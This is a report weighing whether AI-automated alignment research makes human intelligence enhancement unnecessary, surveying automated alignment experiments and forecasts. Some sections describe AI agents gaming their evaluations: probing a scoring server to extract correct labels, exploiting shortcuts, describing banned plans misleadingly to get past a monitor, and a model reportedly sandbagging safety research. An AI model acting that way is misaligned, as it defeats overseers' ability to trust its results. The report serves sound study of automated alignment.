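# Whether AI-Automated Alignment Research Makes Slow Human-Enhancement Routes Obsolete

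## The argument that AI will overtake human enhancement

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Developers currently rely heavily on human judgement to do this. People rate a model's answers, or write the standards by which another model rates them, and training reinforces whatever scores well. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that methods dependent on human supervision will not work for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

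The alignment problem remains open, and researchers disagree about whether the people now working on it can solve it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that they can. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call alignment solvable in principle, but think humans are not yet smart enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. They draw a comparison with alchemists, who could not tell knowing how to make gold from merely feeling that they knew. Humanity survived the alchemists' mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

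Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and blogs as tsvibt, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that researchers cannot learn to align artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) by trial and error, because they would not get another chance after the first serious failure. They would have to get it right by theory and foresight, which requires new ideas and therefore brainpower. This argument depends on the assumption that there will be a single decisive attempt. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, instead expects a fairly continuous series of improvements to existing models, during which developers can adjust their safeguards.

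If today's researchers lack the ability or the time to solve alignment, one proposal is to have AI systems do the research. The other is to produce more capable people through genetic selection or editing, interventions in adult brains, or brain emulation, a computer simulation of a scanned brain detailed enough to think as that brain did. The obsolescence argument is that AI will be doing alignment research long before any such people exist, so there is little reason to work on producing them.

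### Having AI do the research

OpenAI adopted the AI route as a formal goal in July 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align successively more capable systems. To make the first such researcher trustworthy, the team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate tasks too difficult for them to judge alone, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the model. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

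OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. On 17 May 2024, Goldman (2024), in *Fortune*, relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, cited unnamed sources familiar with the team's work who said it had never received the promised computing power. This is a bad sign for any plan that needs a company to reserve resources for safety. But it is weak evidence about whether AI can do alignment research because, if Kahn's sources are right, the team never tested the idea at the intended scale.

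Efforts to automate alignment research continued after the team ended. Leike went to Anthropic, and in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares note disapprovingly that the company now seems to treat AI-produced solutions as a central part of its alignment strategy. Also at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested AI agents against ten kinds of alignment failure in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Leike now describes the automated alignment researcher as "in sight".

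Leike also thinks researchers should aim to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust with it, so that nobody today has to align a superintelligence directly. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses Leike's name for this milestone, an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), and defines it as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. This report uses the term "expert-level automation" for the point at which AI does every part of alignment research as well as top human experts, and treats whether it does so safely as a separate question, as Carlsmith does. He expects that any AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of expert alignment research, but he is much less sure that people would manage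 to get that research out of it safely.

The words "every part" matter because any work left to people limits how fast the whole project can go. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people still do the other 10%, the project runs at most ten times faster. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. Leike responds to doubts that AI will acquire research judgement by saying that judgement calls take up a very small share of his team's time, so automating all the engineering would already help enormously. He may be right about speed, but people would still make the judgement calls, and the quality of those calls would still depend on their insight.

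Expert-level automation also differs from handover, the decision to give AI systems primary responsibility for alignment research. Carlsmith calls the endpoint "hand-off", the stage at which humans play no meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe or good and are "fully obsolete" as alignment researchers. Reaching expert level does not automatically lead to that stage. People could keep supervising AI researchers considerably better than themselves without slowing them down much, since the AI research could run continuously while people read the results and step in when they find a problem. How long this arrangement would last is uncertain, since competition would press developers to drop whatever slows them. While it lasted, people who are good at judging alignment research would still have work to do.

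### Making people smarter

Claims about enhancement usually use IQ points or standard deviations. Test designers scale IQ so that the average score is 100 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 44 is two standard deviations above average (an IQ of 130), and about one in 30,000 is four above (160). About one in a billion is six above (190), which would be some eight people alive today. About one in a trillion is seven above (205), so the odds are roughly a hundred to one against any such person existing in a world of eight billion.

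In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen calls for many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean. He reasons that steering the creation of AGI probably requires solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available, and he doesn't aim higher because that would add risk. The target is best read as a level of rarity, because IQ tests rank people against a sample of other people, and no sample contains anyone who could anchor a score of 205. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, though sufficient for his purposes. He also wants more wisdom, taste and judgement, which may not increase with IQ.

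Strong enhancement, then, means raising people's problem-solving ability well beyond today's best. Weak enhancement is a modest improvement within the existing range. Benson-Tilsen sorts methods by how much they add, with admittedly arbitrary boundaries: under one standard deviation is weak, over two and a half is strong. (The amount added and the level reached are different quantities. A method worth three standard deviations takes an average person to 145 and someone already at 160 to 205.)

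He prefers strong methods because they produce far more people at the top end of the bell curve. If a random 10% of the population used a weak method that adds half a standard deviation, the number of people above IQ 160 would rise to about 1.6 times what it was. If only 1% used a method that adds three standard deviations, the number would rise about fiftyfold. Both results assume that the method works equally well on everyone and that the bell curve holds far from the middle, where data are scarce, but modest errors in either assumption would not close the gap. The mild enhancements already available therefore do little to rebut the obsolescence argument, because the people who are supposed to solve what today's researchers cannot would have to come from strong methods, which are slow.

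### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI reaches expert-level automation of alignment research at some date, A.
2. Enhanced people begin to contribute to research at a later date, H.
3. The alignment research that AI produces is good enough to rely on.
4. Nothing delays A past H.
5. Therefore enhancement adds almost nothing to the chance of solving alignment.

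A coming before H does not by itself make human enhancement useless, though much informal discussion goes straight from the first two premises to that conclusion. If AI researchers reach expert level in one year and enhanced people arrive twenty years later, the enhanced people are unnecessary only if something in between made them so. Premise 3 gives one possible reason, which is that the AI research worked. Premise 4 could fail if a treaty, a slowdown or a technical barrier held AI back while biology caught up, or if H moved earlier.

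The conclusion also follows without premise 3 if the AI research is bad, developers rely on it anyway, and a misaligned superintelligence is running the world by the time the enhanced people have grown up. Enhancement would add nothing in that case either. So "obsolete" can mean that enhanced people come too late, because something has already settled the outcome before H, or that they are not needed, because AI has solved the problem by H.

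| Situation at date H | Too late? | Not needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence has taken control | Yes | No, the problem was never solved |
| AI systems have solved alignment and developers have used the solution | Yes, the outcome is fixed and good | Yes |
| AI systems produce expert-level research, but nobody can establish whether it is sound | No | No |
| A halt has kept AI below expert level | No | No |

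The "too late" claim depends on forecasts of AI progress, the years each enhancement route needs, and the odds that governments or companies slow AI down. The "not needed" claim depends on the quality of AI-produced research and whether anyone can tell good research from bad. A single finding can weaken one claim and strengthen the other. If studies showed that AI-written alignment research contains serious errors that reviewers miss, "not needed" would lose support, while "too late" would gain some, because developers acting on flawed research might cause a disaster sooner.

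The two views also have different practical consequences. Someone who thinks disaster will come before enhancement does has good reason to want AI development halted, and a long enough halt would make enhancement relevant again. That reason doesn't apply to someone who thinks AI will solve the problem.

### Where the main writers stand

Leike is closest to the position that enhancement is "not needed", although his essay is about AI and does not discuss enhancement. His central inference is that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen think that humans as they are now probably could not. On their view, a machine equal to today's best experts might share those experts' limits and produce many hours of inadequate thinking. The usual answer is that such machines could help build better ones, and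 so pass the human level in stages. Carlsmith takes this seriously but allows that expert-level work might not be enough, however much of it is done. Leike himself writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode", because current models are not really superhuman, and he calls the harder problem of aligning superintelligence unsolved.

If neither unaided humans nor expert-level AI can do the alignment research, Carlsmith says the remaining options are never to build superintelligence or to turn to "enhanced human labor". Enhanced people are attractive because they might have human values by default, whereas an AI doing the research has to acquire them through training that could go wrong. He supports careful work on enhancement but worries that it would come "too late". With short timelines and fast AI progress, waiting for it would demand more restraint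 from AI developers than he expects to see.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the claim that enhancement is "not needed." They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that its developers would have no way to check its proposals. They would rather have smarter humans do the work. But they write that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for avoiding death in 2028 or 2032, and that it cannot run alongside continued AI development, since even greatly enhanced researchers would probably need years or decades. In effect they grant that enhancement will come too late unless premise 4 fails, and they are campaigning to make it fail by having the AI companies shut down first.

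Benson-Tilsen concedes that the route he works on could come too late. He calls it reprogenetics, meaning engineering the human germline so that children are born with chosen genetic traits. He writes that it is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, because the children would not have grown up by then. By AGI he means a system likely to take over the world soon after someone creates it. He thinks nobody should be confident about when it will arrive, and he argues that even if the yearly chance of AGI is high, enhancement that arrives late has some value. He does not concede that AI will make enhancement unnecessary, because he thinks alignment is so hard that there is no realistic hope of solving it quickly by any means now available.

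## What AI systems have already done in alignment research

The claim that AI will make enhanced researchers unnecessary depends first on whether AI can do alignment research. Since March 2026 there has been direct evidence that it can do some, most of it from three projects in the Anthropic Fellows Program. In these projects, AI agents (models with tools for writing code, training other models and reading the results) ran alignment experiments with little human help. In two of the projects, the agents outscored human researchers working on the same problem.

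### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise an AI far more capable than themselves, so researchers study a substitute called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model, representing the human supervisor, labels a set of examples and gets some wrong. Researchers then train a larger model, representing the superhuman AI, on those labels. At worst, the larger model reproduces the errors and does no better than the small one. Ideally, it learns the intended task and does as well as it would have with correct labels. Finding a training method that reliably produces the ideal result is an open problem.

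In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. (Leike is one of the co-authors.) They measured success by "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best achievable accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best achievable accuracy is what the same strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could be right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered 5 of the 20 points between them, for a PGR of 0.25. If the student reached only 58%, its PGR would be −0.1, because it would be less accurate than its teacher.

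Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on the task of judging which of two chat responses was better. Their best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. With the invented numbers above, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The models were tiny by current standards, with half a billion parameters in the teacher and four billion in the student, so each training run took under two hours and the agents could try many ideas.

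The authors gave each agent a vague starting suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. The agents then proposed their own hypotheses, wrote the code, ran the experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. They never had the correct labels, only a remote server that returned a PGR for each set of predictions. Without the starting suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. A prescribed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing also made them perform worse, because it stopped them from running a small test of an idea before committing to it.

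One of the resulting methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model's first guess agrees. It then trains the student on the corrected probabilities, uses the trained student to improve the estimates, and trains again. A machine learning researcher would recognise every part of this method. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have.

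The comparison between 0.23 and 0.97 isn't quite fair to the humans, who were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions on the test data as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best, so some of the 0.97 probably reflects selection. Results on tasks that played no part in the search are better evidence, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports them for the two strongest methods. The best one scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, about double the human baseline for code. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate there.

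Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore shows that a fairly good method failed to carry over to a production system, but not whether the best one would have. Wen and colleagues suspect the problem was their implementation, which asked Sonnet for a one-token choice between A and B without letting it reason first. They still conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

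The agents exploited some shortcuts that had nothing to do with supervision. On the maths task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single answer from A to B, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose or fell.

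Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten across hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same kinds of exploits. Testing on harder examples of the same task, a common safeguard, didn't expose the shortcuts, because they also worked on the harder maths and coding examples. The researchers had run the main search on the chat task because it was the most resistant to such exploits, and Anthropic says it disqualified the entries it caught. But anyone relying on agents like these would need to check each promising method on data from an entirely different source.

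In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), independent researchers reused the environment to study persuasion, deception and coercion between two agents. They used stored scores instead of running new evaluations, so the study does not provide a second measurement of the 0.97 result.

### Repairing known failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a research problem about a future situation. The other two projects had agents repair faults that current models already have.

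In the earlier study, *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that starts with a single example of bad behaviour. It guesses what kinds of request trigger the behaviour, generates harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and checks how often the target model fails on each. It then trains the model on a mixture of this material and ordinary training data, adjusting the mixture over about 30 attempts. On a seven-billion-parameter model, A3 cut the failure rate on an outside test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 68% to 42%. On a test of political neutrality, the score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. General ability barely changed in either case. The results were weaker on a Llama model that lost its general abilities easily, where the agent had to devote 85% of the training mixture to preserving them. A3 had little freedom as a researcher, since people chose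 the faults, the basic training technique and the targets, including a failure rate below 5%.

Chen and colleagues gave their agents much more freedom, letting them choose the training method as well as the data. The agents had to fix ten failures in open models with two to seven billion parameters: sycophancy, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

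1. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the literature and write a shared survey, with instructions for reproducing each method they find.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its top choice as a short paper. The system freezes the paper before any result exists, so the agent cannot adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome.
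3. A separate copy of Opus 4.8 reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, or that trains the model on text from a larger model or from the agent itself. Another monitor rejects the method if the code and the paper disagree.
4. The approved program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. An evaluator scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualifies it if its general abilities have fallen too far. The score goes on the leaderboard and the agent begins again, for up to 48 hours or until progress stops.
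6. The leading methods face a benchmark that the agents have never seen or heard of. The researchers pick the method that does best on it and put the resulting model through Petri, an automated audit in which another AI invents conversations meant to provoke the failure.

Like PGR, the score in step 5 is the share of a gap that a method closes, but here the gap runs from the untrained model's result to a perfect one. The evaluator combines the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a very low score on any one benchmark sharply lowers the total. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 32%, while an ordinary average would give it 55%.

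Using several benchmarks proved essential. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks meant to measure the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Jailbreaks showed the same pattern. Three teams each optimised a different benchmark, and none of the winning methods improved, on average, on the benchmarks it hadn't been optimised for.

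The results were much better with the full set of benchmarks. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. The Petri audits showed improvement in almost every case. This is stronger evidence than the weak-to-strong study's, because the agents submitted a trained model and never handled the test questions.

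Chen and colleagues picked each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones in a new setting, so a repair that stops a model lying under pressure may not stop a model lying when instructed to. The highest-scoring methods were also not always the safest. On deception, the Petri audit gave a method near the bottom of the leaderboard 8.1 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, a middling method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. It therefore detected no safety gain from the optimisation between the middle and the top. Chen and colleagues leave the reason open, since they compared only four methods for each of two failures.

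Anthropic also overstates its results when it says in its summary that the repairs did not degrade the models' capabilities. The check on general ability could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and every one of those methods passed. The check ruled out a collapse, but a developer would be unlikely to accept a ten-point loss in a product without further work.

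### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Participants could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The research team implemented each idea and ran it three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

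Two caveats from the paper weaken this comparison considerably. The humans submitted written proposals and couldn't revise them in light of results, while the agents revised their methods for up to two days. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards because the highest of that many noisy measurements is likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison. They also acknowledge that researchers at the leading AI companies, with more time and better resources, might have produced stronger ideas than the people they recruited.

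In the deception results, the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on which human proposals they are compared with. Anthropic's chart compares the agents' 85% with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the best human closed roughly two thirds of the gap without running any experiments. That person's proposal and the agents' best method shared the core idea of training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question, using its own honest answers as examples.

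The agents' version added pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so the model has to respond to the statement's truth and can't just learn to contradict whatever the user inserts. Someone who had watched earlier versions fail would be likely to make this change. On deception, at least, the agents' advantage probably came more from repeated testing than from a better initial idea.

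Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas help the agents. They started 30 new runs from a human idea, which the agents were told to implement faithfully and then improve. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. Their methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. For repairs of this kind, a good idea from an experienced researcher gave the agents almost no help, and it is hard to see why a somewhat better idea from an enhanced researcher would help much more.

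But the agents built on human ideas, since every run began with a survey of the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, and on power seeking, 95% came from one family of methods. AI judges rated the winning methods for these two failures about as novel as the human proposals. When the researchers made the agents submit only ideas that a judge considered surprising, the novelty ratings rose well above those of the human proposals. In the Petri audits, the more novel method was much safer on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy. Tasks with a well-developed literature are poorly suited to testing whether AI can match people at original research.

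The human comparison also leaves out who designed the tests. Chen and colleagues describe dividing the work so that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The case for handing the search to agents is already strong on cost, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processor, compared with $150 an hour for each human researcher.

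### Cheating, and a trial on a frontier model

Chen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 check all 1,601 attempts for cheating by searching the records of the agent's actions and reasoning. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%, which the researchers excluded. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise the score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by describing it misleadingly (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

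The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to write out its intention to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not do so. The researchers add that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The low rate is also partly due to better design, because an agent that submits a trained model can't extract test answers one at a time, as agents did in the weak-to-strong study.

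Most of these experiments used a strong model to align weaker ones, but developers who rely on AI for alignment would eventually need a model to align its own more capable successor. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable on a general index of AI ability (158 against 156). Sonnet tried over 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

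This is an impressive result for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the main experiment. Petri was an independent check in that experiment, but here it was the optimisation target, so the 65% may partly reflect fitting to the test. The unfinished model had also already received some alignment training. The score covers only the ten failures, while Anthropic's own training has to deal with many more, so it doesn't follow that 2,400 examples could replace that training. None of the experiments tested whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which production models undergo.

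### What the tasks have in common

The title of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* is broader than the paper's evidence. The claim in the abstract is narrower, that automation may soon be practical for "well-characterized failures". That restriction applies to all three projects, because in each, people had defined a numerical measure of success before the agents began.

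In the weak-to-strong study, the researchers scored results against correct labels they had held back. Zhang and colleagues gave A3 an example of the fault and a rate to get below. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, then read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that the labels were right and the questions provoked the behaviour. The agents did none of this setup work. Anthropic says explicitly that it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that the weak-to-strong result is not a sign that its models are "general-purpose alignment scientists".

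Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need research taste, the sense of which ideas will work, if they can try enough ideas. Their results support this where a trial takes an hour or two and its score is reliable. Chen and colleagues point out that some harder failures may appear only when a model works on something for days. Each trial would then be slow and expensive, so agents could run far fewer of them and taste would matter again. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

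More searching can make results worse when the score is a poor match for the real question. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three automated projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that the metrics agents were optimising often failed to capture the task's intent. The agents sometimes cheated blatantly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when they would. A run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes in dense jargon, and people who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened.

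Anthropic suggests a way to extend these results beyond tasks with a score. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains, developers could use it to train AI to judge vaguer kinds of research, such as whether a project is worth doing. This possibility is a good reason to work on weak-to-strong supervision in particular. But the best method so far scored 0.97 on chat and only 0.47 on code, and the researchers could see that drop only because they had the correct answers for the code. On a question where nobody has the answers, they couldn't check whether the method had worked. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that in alignment, an undetected error could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anything exposes the error.

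Wen and colleagues expect people to spend more of their time designing evaluations, and they present their agents as a way to free researchers for the "vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". If they are right, the case for more capable people has to rest on that work, because the agents already do better on well-specified problems than the experienced researchers who proposed ideas for them.

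## When AI might do the rest of alignment research

Date A, the arrival of expert-level automation, depends on every part of alignment research, including the parts where nobody can score the work. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the field into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to look for. Conceptual research means working out what alignment is, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data.

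Empirical alignment research needs nearly the same abilities as research on making AI more capable. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects AI to take over both at about the same time, and he sees little point in trying to automate the alignment work sooner. He counts designing benchmarks and metrics as conceptual work, although it is often the hardest part of an experiment. By that division, the agents that beat human researchers at Anthropic were mostly doing empirical research, and people had done the conceptual part by choosing the benchmarks.

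Direct alignment work is engineering, and developers already automate some of it, for instance by having one model rate another's answers during training. Cotton-Barratt imagines an extreme case in which an AI considers each proposed change to itself and accepts the ones that would make it more aligned. The AI would already need to care about alignment and be honest with itself, or its changes could make it worse. He admits that developers would find it hard to know whether they were starting with such a system.

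Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no verifiable sign of progress. An agent tuning a training method learns within hours whether accuracy rose, but when an agent proposes a new account of what makes an AI's goals safe, neither it nor the people training it get such a signal. Cotton-Barratt suggests curating training data, building better tools around existing models and writing benchmarks for conceptual work, but whoever writes those benchmarks must be able to recognise good conceptual research.

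### Research without a score

AI can do extremely difficult theoretical work when a machine can check the result. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The original was 17.4 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

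People soon fall behind when they have to check AI agents' work themselves. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) got a large body of notes, paper drafts and formal proofs from their agents within weeks, covering five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. They estimate that reviewing it all would take them months.

Originality is another weakness. Times Higher Education describes an early study in which more than 40 researchers from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere followed 936 AI agents for 12 weeks. People chose broad themes, such as interpretability and the later stages of training language models. Each agent picked its own hypothesis and typically took a single study from literature review to publication. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher on experimental rigour, clarity and how well their claims matched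 their evidence. But 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

That gap is large, though it partly reflects how the agents chose their topics. Without human direction, they clustered around small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. And 20% may still be a lot of papers. If the rate holds for all 936 studies, the agents produced about 187 papers with something new in three months, and the remaining difficulty is finding the good ones. The agents did that badly when they judged papers by text alone, because they overlooked errors in the code. Running the code and data exposed flaws they had missed, but a conceptual argument about alignment usually has no code to run.

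*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could carry out a whole research project. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the graders unambiguously rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

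The agents had started well, with research directions close to those the original authors had taken. They then ruled these out after tests on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The researchers had told the agents to get AI reviews of their drafts, and across dozens of rounds no review recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents needed to redesign the study in response, but they mostly added caveats to their findings.

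Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in nearly all the same ways, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude. The result is good evidence that mid-2026 agents could not manage weeks of open-ended research, but weak evidence about how long that will remain true.

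Research judgement seems to be improving. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though the tasks had verifiable answers. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, describes TasteVal, another test of experimental judgement, on which the rate of improvement depends heavily on the measure. Performance doubled about every three months on a measure based on experimental computing, but only every 14.6 months on the final quality reached with a fixed budget.

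Accounts from inside OpenAI suggest that AI contributes less to the ideas behind safety work than to those behind pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. According to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas in their part of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining specialists said they had developed some ideas jointly with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with important suggestions. Pretraining has an unusually clear measure of success, so this difference is what one would expect if AI acquires judgement first where results are easy to score. The sample is tiny, though, and one pretraining researcher doubted that people would keep their advantage in choosing ideas for long.

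A benchmark for safety research might speed up this automation. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes a large collection of "number-go-up" tasks, meaning problems with a numerical result that anyone can verify, such as finding a planted flaw in a model or making a model resist jailbreaks. Developers could use it to decide which tasks to delegate. It could also help catch models that deliberately underperform, which frmsaul says OpenAI has already caught GPT-6 Astra doing on safety research. But frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and that some questions are hard to express as a number, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. A high score would therefore leave A's date largely uncertain.

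### What the forecasts date

Forecasters have mostly tried to predict when AI will reach milestones in coding, AI research and general ability. They disagree partly because they define those milestones differently.

OpenAI has the most specific corporate target. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Jackson Chen, 2026) reports that the company hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI says it already has an intern that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the change may come from staff giving the agents different work. The figures also describe tasks that take hours,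 while the papers in the Kirgis study had taken their authors months.

The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group published a simple model based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate:

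months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. But the current uplift is uncertain. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found values between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study it considered biased downwards, while Anthropic employees gave an average of 4 in a survey. Starting from 1.1 would move the date to October 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead, who allowed more for unknown limitations, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

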